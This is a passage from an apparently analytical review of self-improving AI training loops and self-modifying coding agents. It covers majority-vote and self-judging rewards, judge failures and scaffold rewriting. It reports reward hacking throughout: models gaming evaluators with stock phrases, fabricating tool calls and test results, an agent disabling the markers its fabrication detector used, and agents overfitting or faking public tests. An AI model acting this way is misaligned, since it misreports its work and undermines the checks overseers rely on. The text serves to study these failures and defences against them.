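The untrained model scored about 14 per cent in Python and 53 per cent in the small language. In Python, even the self-agreement reward worked nearly as well as one based on the real output when the gate was in place. Without the gate, the self-agreement reward led to the collapse described earlier, and the gap between agreement and accuracy approached its maximum of 1.

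Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate is enough for stability, and that no reward they tested is enough without one. The small language is an awkward case for the second claim. Four runs there had the gate off, and their outcome depended on the reward. The two that rewarded real outputs stayed near the untrained score, while the two that rewarded self-agreement fell well below it. Pu and colleagues answer that the language acts as a gate because it cannot produce an ambiguous program. That is reasonable, but it changes the claim to one about whether problems have definite answers, however the builders ensure that.

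The proposer's reward may have contributed to the collapse in Python. It is highest for a problem that the solver never gets right, whereas Absolute Zero gives such a problem no reward. This encourages the proposer to write programs with unpredictable output. If the solver's answers are marked against the output that the proposer claims, the proposer can do equally well by claiming a wrong one. None of the seven combinations includes Absolute Zero's rule, so the experiment doesn't show how far a better reward would have reduced the need for a gate.

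Surprisingly, among the ungated Python runs with self-agreement, accuracy fell faster when the proposer's reward used real outputs than when it used the proposer's own claims. Pu and colleagues suggest that a better-informed proposer writes cleaner programs, on which the solver's answers agree sooner. Once all the answers agree, GRPO provides no learning signal, so nothing corrects a shared mistake.

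The explanation is possible but weakly supported. Elsewhere the paper argues that agreement is easiest on ambiguous problems, which seems to count against it. Both runs also ended near zero, so the effect is only on how fast they fell. In the small language, the run with the better-informed proposer ended higher, at 38 per cent against 18.

They also tested leaky gates, which let through a fixed share of the programs that should have failed. A 5 per cent leak widened the gap between self-agreement and accuracy during training from 0.16 to 0.44, but test accuracy barely changed, from 67.4 to 66.8 per cent. When the leak was raised from 20 to 40 per cent, accuracy on the kind of problem used in training fell from 65 to 0.4 per cent. An average that included other tasks was still slightly above its starting value at the 40 per cent leak, so a developer who watched only that average would have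 missed this drop.

In another run, the gate was strict for 150 steps and then leaked 5 per cent. After 500 steps, accuracy was 48 per cent, compared with 69 per cent when the gate was strict throughout. This is odd, because a leak present from the start did almost no harm, yet one introduced later lowered accuracy by about 20 points. Differences between individual runs may explain this, but Pu and colleagues report no repeats that could confirm it.

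These results all come from one model with 4 billion weights and two versions of one task, predicting what a program outputs. The differences in Python are so large that they are unlikely to be luck, and they make a good case for first screening out problems without definite answers. They do not show that admission rules generally matter more than rewards. Even with the same strict Lean checker in all of Bailey and colleagues' runs, the proposer drifted when its reward depended only on difficulty, but not when the reward included the Guide's score.

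### Keeping the problems new

A check on which problems qualify for training can keep a self-improvement loop stable, but the model may still stop improving. Late in Pu and colleagues' strictest run, fewer than 1 per cent of the proposed programs qualified for training. The model learned quickly while new problems were coming in, more slowly while it practised on stored ones, and hardly at all after that.

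One remedy is to reward problems for being new. R-Zero's penalty compares questions only within a batch, so a proposer can return to the same kind of question in every round without penalty. In *OCNR*, Lee, Nam and colleagues (2026) train a detector on the problems that the solver has already practised on, and the proposer loses reward when a new problem is too close to them. The detector uses the solver's internal representation of a problem instead of its wording, so changing the names and numbers in an old exercise should not make it count as new. They report that this prevented the usual decline and let models improve over many more rounds in mathematics and code. This is consistent with the single run described earlier, in which the novelty of a model's own text reached zero one round before accuracy peaked. But a reward for novelty is another measure that a proposer can exploit, for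 instance with problems that are merely strange.

*CompassPlay* (2026) tries to reward usefulness more directly. It estimates how training on a proposed problem would change the solver's weights, and rewards the proposer when that change points in the same direction as the change from training on a set of reference problems. In code, this improved on Absolute Zero's average scores. In Lean, where the references were problems the solver had already proved, the proposer could learn to copy the reference problems in its prompt, because training on a copy pushes the weights in the rewarded direction. Adding a weight for novelty reduced the copying. The corrected method matched what a difficulty-based reward had achieved after 150 rounds, using 40 per cent fewer hours of computing.

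Other researchers bring in material from outside the loop. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), Yu, Liang and colleagues extend R-Zero by showing the proposer a few human-written examples and selecting problems of medium difficulty from both human and generated collections. They compare their method with SPICE, which retrieves passages from a large collection of documents and builds questions whose answers are in the text. The passages supply facts the proposer might not otherwise produce, and they allow marking to rely on something other than the solver's own answers. Bailey and colleagues place *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, by Choi, Kaya and colleagues, in the same family because it also ties the generated problems to real data.

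Models can also use documents to write open-ended tasks, not only questions with short, checkable answers. In *SCOPE* (2026), the proposer writes such tasks, and the solver searches for material over several steps before it answers. The training used only open-ended tasks, but the models also improved by up to 13.8 points on questions with short answers, where they did better than a GRPO baseline trained on existing data. The method still needed quality gates and a length penalty, each of which prevented a different form of reward hacking.

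## Acting as one's own judge

When no program can check the answers, as with essays or travel plans, the easiest evaluator to use is the model that wrote them. It can grade each answer, or it can answer the same question many times and treat its most common answer as correct, as R-Zero's solver does.

### Grading one's own answers

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, tried grading with Llama 2 70B, an openly available model with 70 billion weights. They first fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade. Each round then went like this:

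1. A separate model, which never changes, writes new requests in the style of the human-written ones.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each request.
3. The same model marks every answer out of 5, with a point each for qualities such as relevance and clarity. It marks each answer three times, and the average counts.
4. The best and worst answers to each request form a pair, unless their marks are equal.
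5. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains the model to make the better answer of each pair more probable relative to the worse one. The loss has the same form as SPIN's, but the answer that the model marked highest takes the place of the human one.

Before any self-training, the fine-tuned model's answers beat those of GPT-4 Turbo in 9.9 per cent of comparisons, as judged by GPT-4. This rose to 15.4 per cent after one round and 20.4 per cent after two. Yuan and colleagues also found that the model got better at ranking answers as people do, so each round could supply better training data than the last. They expected this effect to run out eventually.

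Performance on mathematics and logical reasoning did not improve. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the training mainly helped the model use its existing knowledge, which fits the sharpening account. They also used Claude 2, a model from another company, to decide when to stop each round of training, so the loop had some outside help. GPT-4 is also a learned judge, so it may share some of the preferences that steered the loop, such as a preference for long answers.

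### Voting on the answer

A model can also label its own training questions by majority vote, without grading any answers. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on the questions it has to answer, without seeing the correct answers. The model writes 64 answers to a question, and the most common final answer becomes the label. GRPO then trains the model on 32 of the 64, with a reward of 1 for matching the label and 0 otherwise. The updated model writes the answers for the next vote.

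Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, went from 12.9 to 40.2 per cent on the 2024 AIME and from 46.7 to 83.4 per cent on MATH-500, an easier set of problems. A general-purpose Llama model with 8 billion weights went from 4.6 to 10.0 per cent and from 48.6 to 63.7 per cent on the same two tests. The models were trained on the test questions, so these are not held-out scores, but the Qwen model also improved on tests it had not been trained on. A few results were flat or worse. For example, the Qwen model fell from 29.1 to 27.7 per cent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

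A model that is wrong 87 per cent of the time can still label its own training data, because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. If a model gives the right answer to a question on 30 per cent of tries and seven different wrong answers on 10 per cent each, the most common of 64 answers will nearly always be the right one. Training the model towards that answer can then raise its accuracy on the question from 30 per cent to nearly 100.

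The danger is easier to see on a question with only two possible answers. If each of nine samples is right with probability p, independently of the others, then

P(majority right) = Σ (k = 5 to 9) C(9, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)⁹⁻ᵏ,

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of nine. With p at 60 per cent, the majority is right 73 per cent of the time. With p at 40 per cent, it is right 27 per cent of the time.

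Training makes the winning answer more probable, so the next vote is more lopsided. On the first question, once p has risen to 70 per cent, the right answer wins 90 per cent of votes, and at 80 per cent it wins 98 per cent. On the second question, p falls to 30 per cent and then 20, and the wrong answer wins by the same margins. An unlucky run of early votes can send either question the other way, but the usual result is this:

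| | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the start (%) | 60 | 40 |
| Average reward at the start | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Accuracy after training (%) | 100 | 0 |
| Average reward after training | 1 | 1 |

The reward rises identically on both questions, while average accuracy stays at 50 per cent. If two-thirds of the questions were like A, average accuracy would rise from 53 to 67 per cent. Once all the samples agree, they receive the same reward, so GRPO has no differences to learn from and the wrong answer stays in place.

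*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates errors due to chance in a small sample from errors that arise because the model's most common answer is wrong. Taking more samples reduces only the first kind of error. With 65 samples, the majority is right about 95 per cent of the time on question A but only about 5 per cent of the time on question B, where the model's most common answer is wrong. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that hard questions are more often like B.

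Other researchers have tried to catch popular wrong answers before training reinforces them. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks answers with outside tools, so a verified answer can overturn the majority vote. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only when agreement is strong, and uses unpopular answers as examples of what to avoid. A strict agreement threshold doesn't help with a mistake the model makes nearly every time, because agreement on that mistake is also strong.

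By this arithmetic, training should at best match the starting model's majority vote, yet Zuo and colleagues' models beat it. The same weights answer every question, so training on the correctly labelled questions probably changed the majority answer on some others from wrong to right. Some of the improvement may also be unrelated to the votes, since Qwen models have improved at mathematics even when trained with random rewards.

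### One answer for every question

Shared weights can also do damage. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* applied majority-vote training to Qwen2.5-Math-7B for longer, on three large sets of problems, and tested the model on contest problems it had not trained on. Peak accuracy was about double the starting level, whichever set the model trained on. On two of the sets, that peak matched the accuracy reached by training on the true answers.

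The third set, DAPO, has about 17,000 harder problems. Accuracy at first rose as fast as in training with true answers, peaked after 400 to 600 steps, and then collapsed. When it collapsed, the reward and the KL divergence from the starting model both jumped. The collapsed model wrote what looked like random text and then gave nearly the same final answer to every question.

That behaviour earns the highest possible reward, because if every sample answers "1" to every question, every vote is unanimous. The two-question example doesn't show this because it treats each question separately, so the model stays right on question A. In a real model, learning one fixed answer may be easier than learning to solve thousands of hard problems, and that answer replaces the model's right answers as well as its wrong ones.

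When the researchers trained on only the 30 questions of the 2024 AIME, accuracy did not collapse. The model settled on a consistent answer to each question, and the learning signal then disappeared. The researchers suspect that a large training set makes collapse more likely because new questions keep pushing the model towards agreement. This may explain why the TTRL experiments, which also used small sets, did not end in collapse.

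The researchers found several ways to prevent or delay the collapse on DAPO:

- They stopped training when accuracy peaked on a small set of problems with known answers, amounting to 1 per cent of the data.
- They took all the votes once, from the starting model, and kept those labels fixed. A single answer for every question then no longer matches most labels. Accuracy was about as good as with fresh votes, and training was stable.
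- They trained only on the easiest third of the problems. This worked even when they judged easiness by how strongly the model's answers agreed, which requires no correct answers.

Fixed labels can't improve as the model does. They still did about as well as fresh votes, which suggests that updating the labels contributed little to the gain, at least for this one model.

### When "yes" becomes easy to get

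A grader can fail in much the same way as a vote. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) showed an evaluator each answer with the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the evaluator gave to "Yes". In the main experiment, the evaluator was the model being trained, Qwen3-4B-Base.

Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rose from about 30 per cent to over 90, almost exactly as it did with true answers. But Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) measured the same untrained model at 87 per cent in *J-Zero*, using a different prompt and more flexible marking. Much of the rise therefore probably came from the model learning to present its answer in the required form.

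Rentschler and Roberts then kept training the model, and its accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. Its reasoning turned into stock phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", or many repetitions of the final answer. Averaging the verdicts of four models made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse, because the model being trained found phrases that worked on most of the four.

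Giving the evaluator a few correct answers helped much more. Accuracy held steady when the evaluator had the answers to 10 per cent of the questions, and slipped slightly with only 1 per cent. Rentschler and Roberts think the known answers anchor the evaluator's standard of correctness.

The logarithm may also explain why so few are enough. Raising the probability of "Yes" from 90 to 99 per cent adds only about 0.1 to the reward. If the evaluator can see that an answer is wrong and gives "Yes" a probability of 1 in 1,000, the reward is −6.9. One such answer can outweigh the gain on about 70 others, and the model cannot identify which questions will expose a wrong answer.

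### More convincing, but no more correct

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured how far a judge's approval of answers can diverge from their correctness. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each GSM8K training problem and, acting as judge, approved or rejected each one without seeing the correct answer. Zhou then used DPO to train the model to prefer the approved answers. After two rounds, Zhou compared the model's final answers to 1,319 test problems with the correct ones, which were never shown to the judge or used in training.

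The judge's pass rate rose from 72 to 94 per cent, but accuracy stayed at about 20 per cent. When Zhou ran the same loop with the true answers as the reward, the judge's pass rate did not diverge from accuracy, and accuracy rose by about 3 points. The divergence therefore seems to have been caused by the judge's verdicts rather than the training method.

How large the gap can get depends on how many answers are wrong. If a is the accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that the judge approves, and m the share of right answers that it rejects, then

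pass rate − accuracy = (1 − a)f − am ≤ 1 − a.

At 20 per cent accuracy, the gap can't exceed 80 points, because the judge can at most approve all of the wrong answers. In Zhou's experiment, training produced a gap of 74 points, close to that limit.

Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer in a fixed format without reasoning first. When the model could reason, it started at 84 per cent accuracy and the gap reached only 9 points. There was no inflation on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where accuracy was 89 per cent. A loop is therefore most prone to inflation on problems that are too hard for its model, where improvement would be most useful.

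In a coding test without the artificial restriction, a smaller Qwen3 model reasoned normally and wrote 16 programs for each problem, and Zhou selected one that the model approved. Compared with taking a single program, this raised the pass rate on hidden tests only from 27 to 29 per cent. The gap between the model's approval rate and the pass rate grew from 20 to 59 percentage points.

Other judges also approved more of the wrong GSM8K answers after the training, although the model had trained only against its own verdicts:

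| Judge | Wrong answers approved before training (%) | Wrong answers approved after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65 | 91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48 | 57 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76 | 92 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57 | 77 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all approve | 44 | 55 |

These figures come from the run with the smallest effect on the three-judge panel. Over three runs, the panel approved an average of 65 per cent of the wrong answers after training. It was a weak filter even before training, when it approved 44 per cent. If the judges' errors were independent, a wrong answer would rarely get past all three, but the judges tended to approve the same ones. Using the panel's verdict as the reward raised its approval of wrong answers to 73 per cent, and Qwen3-14B, which had no part in the reward, also approved more of them.

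Zhou wrote this preprint alone, and the models are small, with 1.7 to 14 billion weights. Most of the training experiments used school mathematics and ran for only two rounds. When Zhou repeated the loop with Gemma-3-12B, approval drifted from accuracy in three of five runs. The evidence that these judges can fail together is fairly strong, but it doesn't show how often a larger model would drift in ordinary training.

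### Answering before judging

Zhou also found a defence, which is to make the judge write down its own answer before using the proposed one. In a test on 128 problems, the judge then approved 1.2 per cent of the wrong answers, compared with 72 per cent when it was told to work out the problem with the proposed answer in view. The proposed answer was visible in both cases. Zhou concludes that judges had been letting it influence their own working.

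A judge that gives its own answer before judging the model's will approve a wrong answer only if it has made the same mistake. Its false approval rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate, which was 7 per cent here. But only the judge could reason, so it was right 93 per cent of the time and the model only 20. The judge would not have that advantage in a loop where both reason equally well.

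When this verdict was the training reward, the judge approved none of about 380 wrong answers. The method prevented false gains, but accuracy stayed flat.

Committing first also means that an answer is rewarded for matching the judge's, so if the judge is wrong, training rewards the same wrong answer. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) argues that a judge with no correct answer to consult can rely only on its own ability to solve the problem. In Zhou's coding test, committing first helped a judge with 8 billion weights but slightly harmed one with 1.7 billion, whose own programs were mostly wrong.

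Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, saw both outcomes with stronger models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote short programs, and a selection loop kept the ones that scored best on visible tests and with a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. The table counts the programs, out of 96 per run, that scored well but failed hidden tests:

| Task | Ordinary judging, two runs | Committing first, two runs |
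|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Reading durations from text | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

On the duration task, the judge's own program accepted badly formed input. In one of the two runs, the selected programs ended with exactly the same score as the judge on the hidden tests. The perfect result on the interval task may be partly luck, because in separate trials the judge solved it only once in three attempts.

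Gozel suggests having the judge solve the tasks beforehand and checking its solutions with hidden tests, which cost about 15 pence for the larger judge. A judge's size is a poor substitute for this check. Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model, solved the interval task in all three attempts, and only 4 of 96 programs fooled it under ordinary judging. The study has four small tasks and one author, so it gives little idea of how common either outcome is. Gozel also examined 24 relevant default judge settings from eight widely used software tools, and none makes the judge commit to an answer first.

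### Training the judge too

A judge that never changes may eventually be unable to tell a good answer from a better one. In self-rewarding training, the model judges its own answers, so the judge changes as the model trains, but nothing directly rewards good judging. Rentschler and Roberts found little difference between a judge that changed with the model and a frozen copy, so getting better at answering doesn't seem to make a model much better at judging.

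*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds a third role to the self-rewarding loop, in which the model also grades its own gradings and trains on which were better. The model's agreement with human rankings rose from 57.7 per cent after the first round to 66.6 per cent after the second, then fell to 63.0 per cent by the fourth. A comparison model without the third role fell from 63.0 to 61.5 per cent. The extra training seems to have helped at first, but the judge did not keep improving.

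Chu and colleagues avoid using the judge's own verdicts to train it. J-Zero has a proposer, a solver and a judge, and it gets its training pairs from how the answers came about:

- The solver's answer should beat the proposer's answer to the same task, because only the solver trains to answer well.
- An answer built up from the solver's answers to easier subtasks should beat the solver's answer in a single attempt.

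The loss again has the same form as SPIN's, with the judge's scores in place of SPIN's. The assumptions behind the pairs are not always true. When Chu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the answers, the solver's answer beat the proposer's 88 per cent of the time in the first round and about 66 per cent later. The answer built from subtasks won only 21 per cent of the time at first, passed 50 per cent in the fourth round and later reached 70 to 80 per cent. Since the two kinds of pair were equally common in the training data, little more than half of the first round's labels were right.

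A judge that merely came to agree with the solver would also give it rising scores, so those scores can't show that the judge improved. Better evidence comes from RM-Bench, a set of answer pairs from outside the loop for which the better answer is known. Over ten rounds, the judge's accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 92.6 to 94.0 per cent. On the hard pairs, in which the worse answer has the more elaborate style, it rose from 85.1 to 89.9 per cent, and on the easy pairs it fell slightly. This suggests that style misled the judge less often, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the solver had simply learned to exploit the judge's biases.

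The judge's improvement also seems to have helped the solver. With 4-billion-weight models as proposer and solver, average scores on tasks with checkable answers were 54.4 per cent with the changing judge and 52.7 with a frozen one. On open-ended tasks they were 20.8 and 16.4. The two versions performed similarly for three rounds, but then the one with the frozen judge levelled off while the other kept improving through round ten.

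The open-ended scores are less certain because other language models assigned them. Each run also stopped according to the test averages, which may inflate the results slightly, though RM-Bench wasn't used for this. J-Zero's overall gain was only about 1 point when a Llama model was the proposer and solver. The judge started as a reward model that other researchers had trained on preference data, so these experiments don't show whether a model could develop a reliable judge from nothing.

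## Agents that rewrite their own code

Most of the loops described so far train a model, changing its weights. A coding agent can also improve without changing its model, by rewriting its scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control code. The scaffold is all code or text, so an agent that can edit software can edit it. Ren and colleagues note that scaffold changes are usually faster to make and easier to reverse than changes to weights.

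Suppose a model fixes a bug on 40 per cent of independent tries. A scaffold that generates three fixes and always selects a correct one if there is one succeeds 78 per cent of the time (1 − 0.6³). The model is no better, and each bug costs about three times as much to attempt. A rising score can therefore reflect higher spending per task as well as a better program.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

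The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the Gödel machine's proofs with tests on coding problems. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, began with a simple agent that had two tools. One ran commands, and the other could view, create or overwrite whole files. The system keeps an archive of agents, which at first holds only this one, and then repeats five steps:

1. It draws a parent from the archive at random, favouring agents that score well and have few working offspring.
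2. Another model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task that the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a request to a software engineer.
3. The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts more, and the most promising agents get the longest test.
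5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

In the first step, an agent's chance of selection is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n),

where α is the share of tasks it solves and n is the number of its offspring that can still edit code. An agent that solves half of the tasks and has nine such offspring gets a weight of 0.05. An agent that solves only a fifth of the tasks but has no offspring gets almost the same weight, 0.047. Weak agents therefore get a chance to lead somewhere. On the way to the best agent, the score twice fell below that of the parent before rising again.

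Zhang and colleagues ran the loop on two benchmarks, producing 80 new agents on each. SWE-bench consists of real problems from open-source Python projects, and Polyglot consists of programming exercises in several languages. The SWE-bench run used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The agents' changes included ways to view selected lines of a file, to replace a single passage instead of the whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and then use another model call to choose the best.

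The score on SWE-bench rose from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, the score rose from 14 to 38 per cent on the tasks that steered the search, but only from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark. The search tasks therefore overstated the gain by about 7 points, which is expected when a loop picks the best of many noisy scores. The SWE-bench score may also be inflated, because it comes from tasks that steered the search.

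The diagnosing model also had access to the benchmark's hidden tests, so answers might have leaked into the new code. Zhang and colleagues read the logs and code changes and found no sign of memorised answers.

### Did the agents get better at improving themselves?

Zhang and colleagues ran three restricted versions of the loop for comparison. Their best scores on the search tasks, in per cent, were:

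| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| The starting agent makes every change | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| The loop always builds on the best agent so far | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| The loop keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

The version in which the starting agent makes every change is the most relevant to recursive self-improvement. It keeps an archive and produces better agents, but those agents never rewrite other agents or themselves. Letting the improved agents make the changes added 10 or 11 points. It also raised the share of new agents that could still edit code from 32.5 to 51.3 per cent on SWE-bench, which suggests that the improved agents made changes more reliably.

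This is some of the better evidence that a better agent can also be a better improver, although it rests on few runs. Zhang and colleagues repeated only the full method, and only on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3. The versions had equal numbers of attempts, but on SWE-bench the full method cost about twice as much as the version with a fixed rewriter. Part of the improver also never changed, because the agents could not edit the archive's rules and o1 always made the diagnosis.

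The archive seems to matter more than self-modification. Without it, one bad change became the starting point for everything that followed, and the loop made almost no progress.

### Which gains carry over to other models

A scaffold that suits one model may not help another. Zhang and colleagues put different models into the starting agent and the best agent from each search, with these results in per cent:

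| Benchmark and model used in the search | New model | Starting agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| Polyglot, o3-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0 | 33.3 |
| Polyglot, o3-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6 | 36.8 |

They conclude that the improvements generalise across models. That is fair for SWE-bench, but the gains on Polyglot were negligible, at just over 1 point. With the starting agent, the two Claude models already did about as well on Polyglot as o3-mini did with the best agent. The search may therefore have mostly found ways to work around weaknesses in o3-mini that the Claude models did not share.

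The agents' gains also carried over between benchmarks, though unevenly. The best agent from the SWE-bench search scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, about double the starting agent's 14.2 per cent. The best agent from the Polyglot search scored 24.5 per cent on SWE-bench, against 20.0 per cent for the starting agent. Neither search had used the other benchmark, so these were held-out tests, and it is unlikely that the gains came mainly from memorisation.

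A scaffold also cannot supply an ability that the model lacks altogether. In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Tailin Zhou, 2026), a fixed model played text-based games and rewrote its own scaffold between rounds. Its progress scores rose by 15 to 39 points on four games of moderate difficulty but did not improve on NetHack, which was too hard for the model. Zhou also cites evaluations in which automatically rewritten scaffolds overfitted their practice tasks and did no better than using more computing power on each problem.

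Later systems have kept the archive and changed how the loop uses it. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses which agent to modify by the combined results of that agent and its descendants (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Mendel Gödel Machine*). Suppose agent A solves 6 of 10 tasks and its offspring solve 9 of 30, while agent B solves 4 of 10 and its offspring solve 18 of 30. A has the better score, but its lineage has solved 15 of 40 tasks and B's has solved 22 of 40, so the loop is more likely to build on B. The combined result is meant to measure how good an agent is as a starting point for further changes, which its own score may not show.

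In Liu and colleagues' own system, the agent can diagnose problems by studying its attempts at two different tasks, or by comparing its attempt with that of an agent from another lineage, rather than by studying a single failed attempt. They report that rewriting only the scaffold raised the Polyglot score of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open model from 2026, from 50.8 to 93.3 per cent. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that better models have made some older scaffolding unnecessary, but this result suggests that rewriting the scaffold can still improve a recent model's performance substantially.

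### An agent that disabled its detector

Zhang and colleagues also used the Darwin Gödel Machine to reduce fabricated tool use. When given a very long text, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text without running anything. In one log, it reported six passing tests, although none had run.

To detect imitated tool calls, the scaffold wrote special markers into the log whenever a tool really ran. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a call. Each agent attempted three tasks and could score up to two points on each. It earned one point for imitating no tool calls and, only if it earned that point, a second for using tools every time the scaffold called the model.

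One agent reached a perfect average score of 2 after only two modifications in its lineage. It had stopped writing the markers that the check used to detect invented tool results, although its instructions said not to change them. The model could still invent results, but the check could no longer detect them. Zhang and colleagues call this objective hacking, which is reward hacking through a change to the agent's code.

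The new code replaced the markers with a structured record of each tool call, and its comments described the change that way. The change could be read as ordinary tidying, so the incident is not good evidence of an attempt to deceive. The loop would have favoured the change either way because it raised the score.

This happened even though the agents could not see the functions that did the checking. Zhang and colleagues report that objective hacking was more frequent when those functions were visible, but give no rates. Hiding the functions protected only part of the check, because the code that wrote the markers was still in the agent's own files. Moving that code out of the agent's reach would have blocked this route.

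Another lineage improved without objective hacking and reached a score of 1.67. It first got better at recording when a tool had really run, then tried several fixes, such as deleting invented tool calls from the output. Optimising the same measure could therefore produce either a partial solution or a useless perfect score, and telling them apart required reading the code.

### Gains on the public tests alone

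*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (ICLR 2026), by four researchers at the company Weco AI, examines how often code agents raise a visible score without improving the result that matters. The agents in the study repeatedly rewrite other programs, not their own scaffolds, but the selection process is similar. The agent proposes edits, runs a test and builds on the versions that score well.

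The agents ran on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5, usually for 100 steps, on two kinds of task:

- In 43 tasks, the agent had to speed up a kernel, a small program that performs one operation on a graphics chip. The public test timed the kernel on its own. The hidden test put it into a complete model and measured how fast that model trained.
- In 10 tasks, the agent had to improve an algorithm for problems such as scheduling and packing. The public test used a limited set of cases, and the hidden test used the full set.

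The researchers classed 73.8 per cent of the kernel runs and 46.8 per cent of the algorithm runs as reward hacking, meaning that the run improved the public result but not the hidden one. A kernel run met this definition if its public speed-up was above 1.0 and it either had a hidden speed-up of 1.0 or less or failed a hidden test.

This definition includes ordinary failures to generalise. In the algorithm tasks, the researchers describe the hacking as overfitting to the public cases. A useful kernel can also count as hacked. If an operation takes up 2 per cent of training time and the agent makes it 1.3 times as fast, the whole model trains less than half a per cent faster, and a little noise in the timing could hide that. But some single edits do exploit the test, for example by switching off calculations that training needs. The percentages do not separate these cases, so they are more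 useful as estimates of how often a public gain was misleading than as rates of cheating.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reprints the study and extends its approach to larger programs, again with visible and hidden tests. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the answers to the visible tests. Zhao and colleagues also tested a working C compiler that Claude had written under human supervision and that had never been optimised for their tests. It passed 97.8 per cent of the visible tests and 83.3 per cent of the hidden ones. The hidden score was lower mainly because the compiler accepted some invalid programs. The paper reports the difference between visible and hidden scores as a "reward hacking gap" in both cases, although the first program was a fake and the second had an ordinary omission.

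In the kernel study, the problem grew with longer searches, from 26.4 per cent at 10 steps to 57.8 per cent at 100. In the abstract, this is the percentage of reward hacking, while in the body it is the gap between success on the public and hidden tests. The two measures are equal if every run that improves on the hidden tests also improves on the public ones. But that would not explain why the figure at 100 steps is so far below the 78.5 per cent hacking rate for kernel runs without self-critique.

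We would expect the gap between public and hidden test results to widen somewhat even if no program gets worse. A longer search finds public gains on more tasks, and each of those tasks adds to the gap unless its hidden result also improves. Still, most of the later gains on the public test did not carry over to the hidden test, which matters to anyone choosing how long to run such an agent.

The researchers also tried self-critique, in which the model reviews the history of its changes and looks for signs that it is exploiting the test. If it finds any, later prompts include the warning. The share of hacked runs, in per cent, was:

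| When the model reviewed its work | Kernels | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5 | 44.1 |
| After 10% of steps, at random | 81.6 | 39.8 |
| After 15% of steps, at random | 61.5 | 42.7 |
| After 20% of steps, at random | 79.9 | 53.6 |
| After each new best public score | 59.1 | 64.8 |

Reviews after 15 per cent of steps helped with kernels while reviews after 10 or 20 per cent did not, a difference that has no obvious explanation and may be largely chance. Reviewing each new best score worked best for kernels and worst for algorithms, but with only 10 algorithm tasks, even large differences there are uncertain. Self-critique was unreliable, probably because it adds no new test and the public score still determines selection.

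### Accepting changes on hidden scores

A loop can use the hidden score to decide which agents to keep. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system Weco AI built that does this. Each version of the agent works on a set of machine learning and programming tasks and sees only public scores. The system then grades the agent's solutions on private data and keeps the new version only if its average private grade is the highest so far. An agent that only fits the public tests therefore has no advantage. Every version also gets the same dollar budget per task, so it cannot score higher by spending more.

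In eight days, AIDE² tried 99 changes and accepted seven, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The number of accepted changes proves little, because the loop would have accepted about four on average even if all 99 had been useless and the grades had varied only by luck. Two further runs accepted two and four changes. The outer loop was also optimising the private grade, so that grade was no longer an outside check.

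Better evidence comes from four benchmarks that played no part in the selection. Srikanth and colleagues compared the final agent with the starting agent and with one that Weco's staff had developed over two years. Higher scores are better:

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Final agent | Staff-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench, programming contests | 1,536 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench, machine learning contests | 0.678 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
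| FML-Bench, machine learning research (%) | 15.0 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| WeatherBench 2, weather forecasting | 0.262 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

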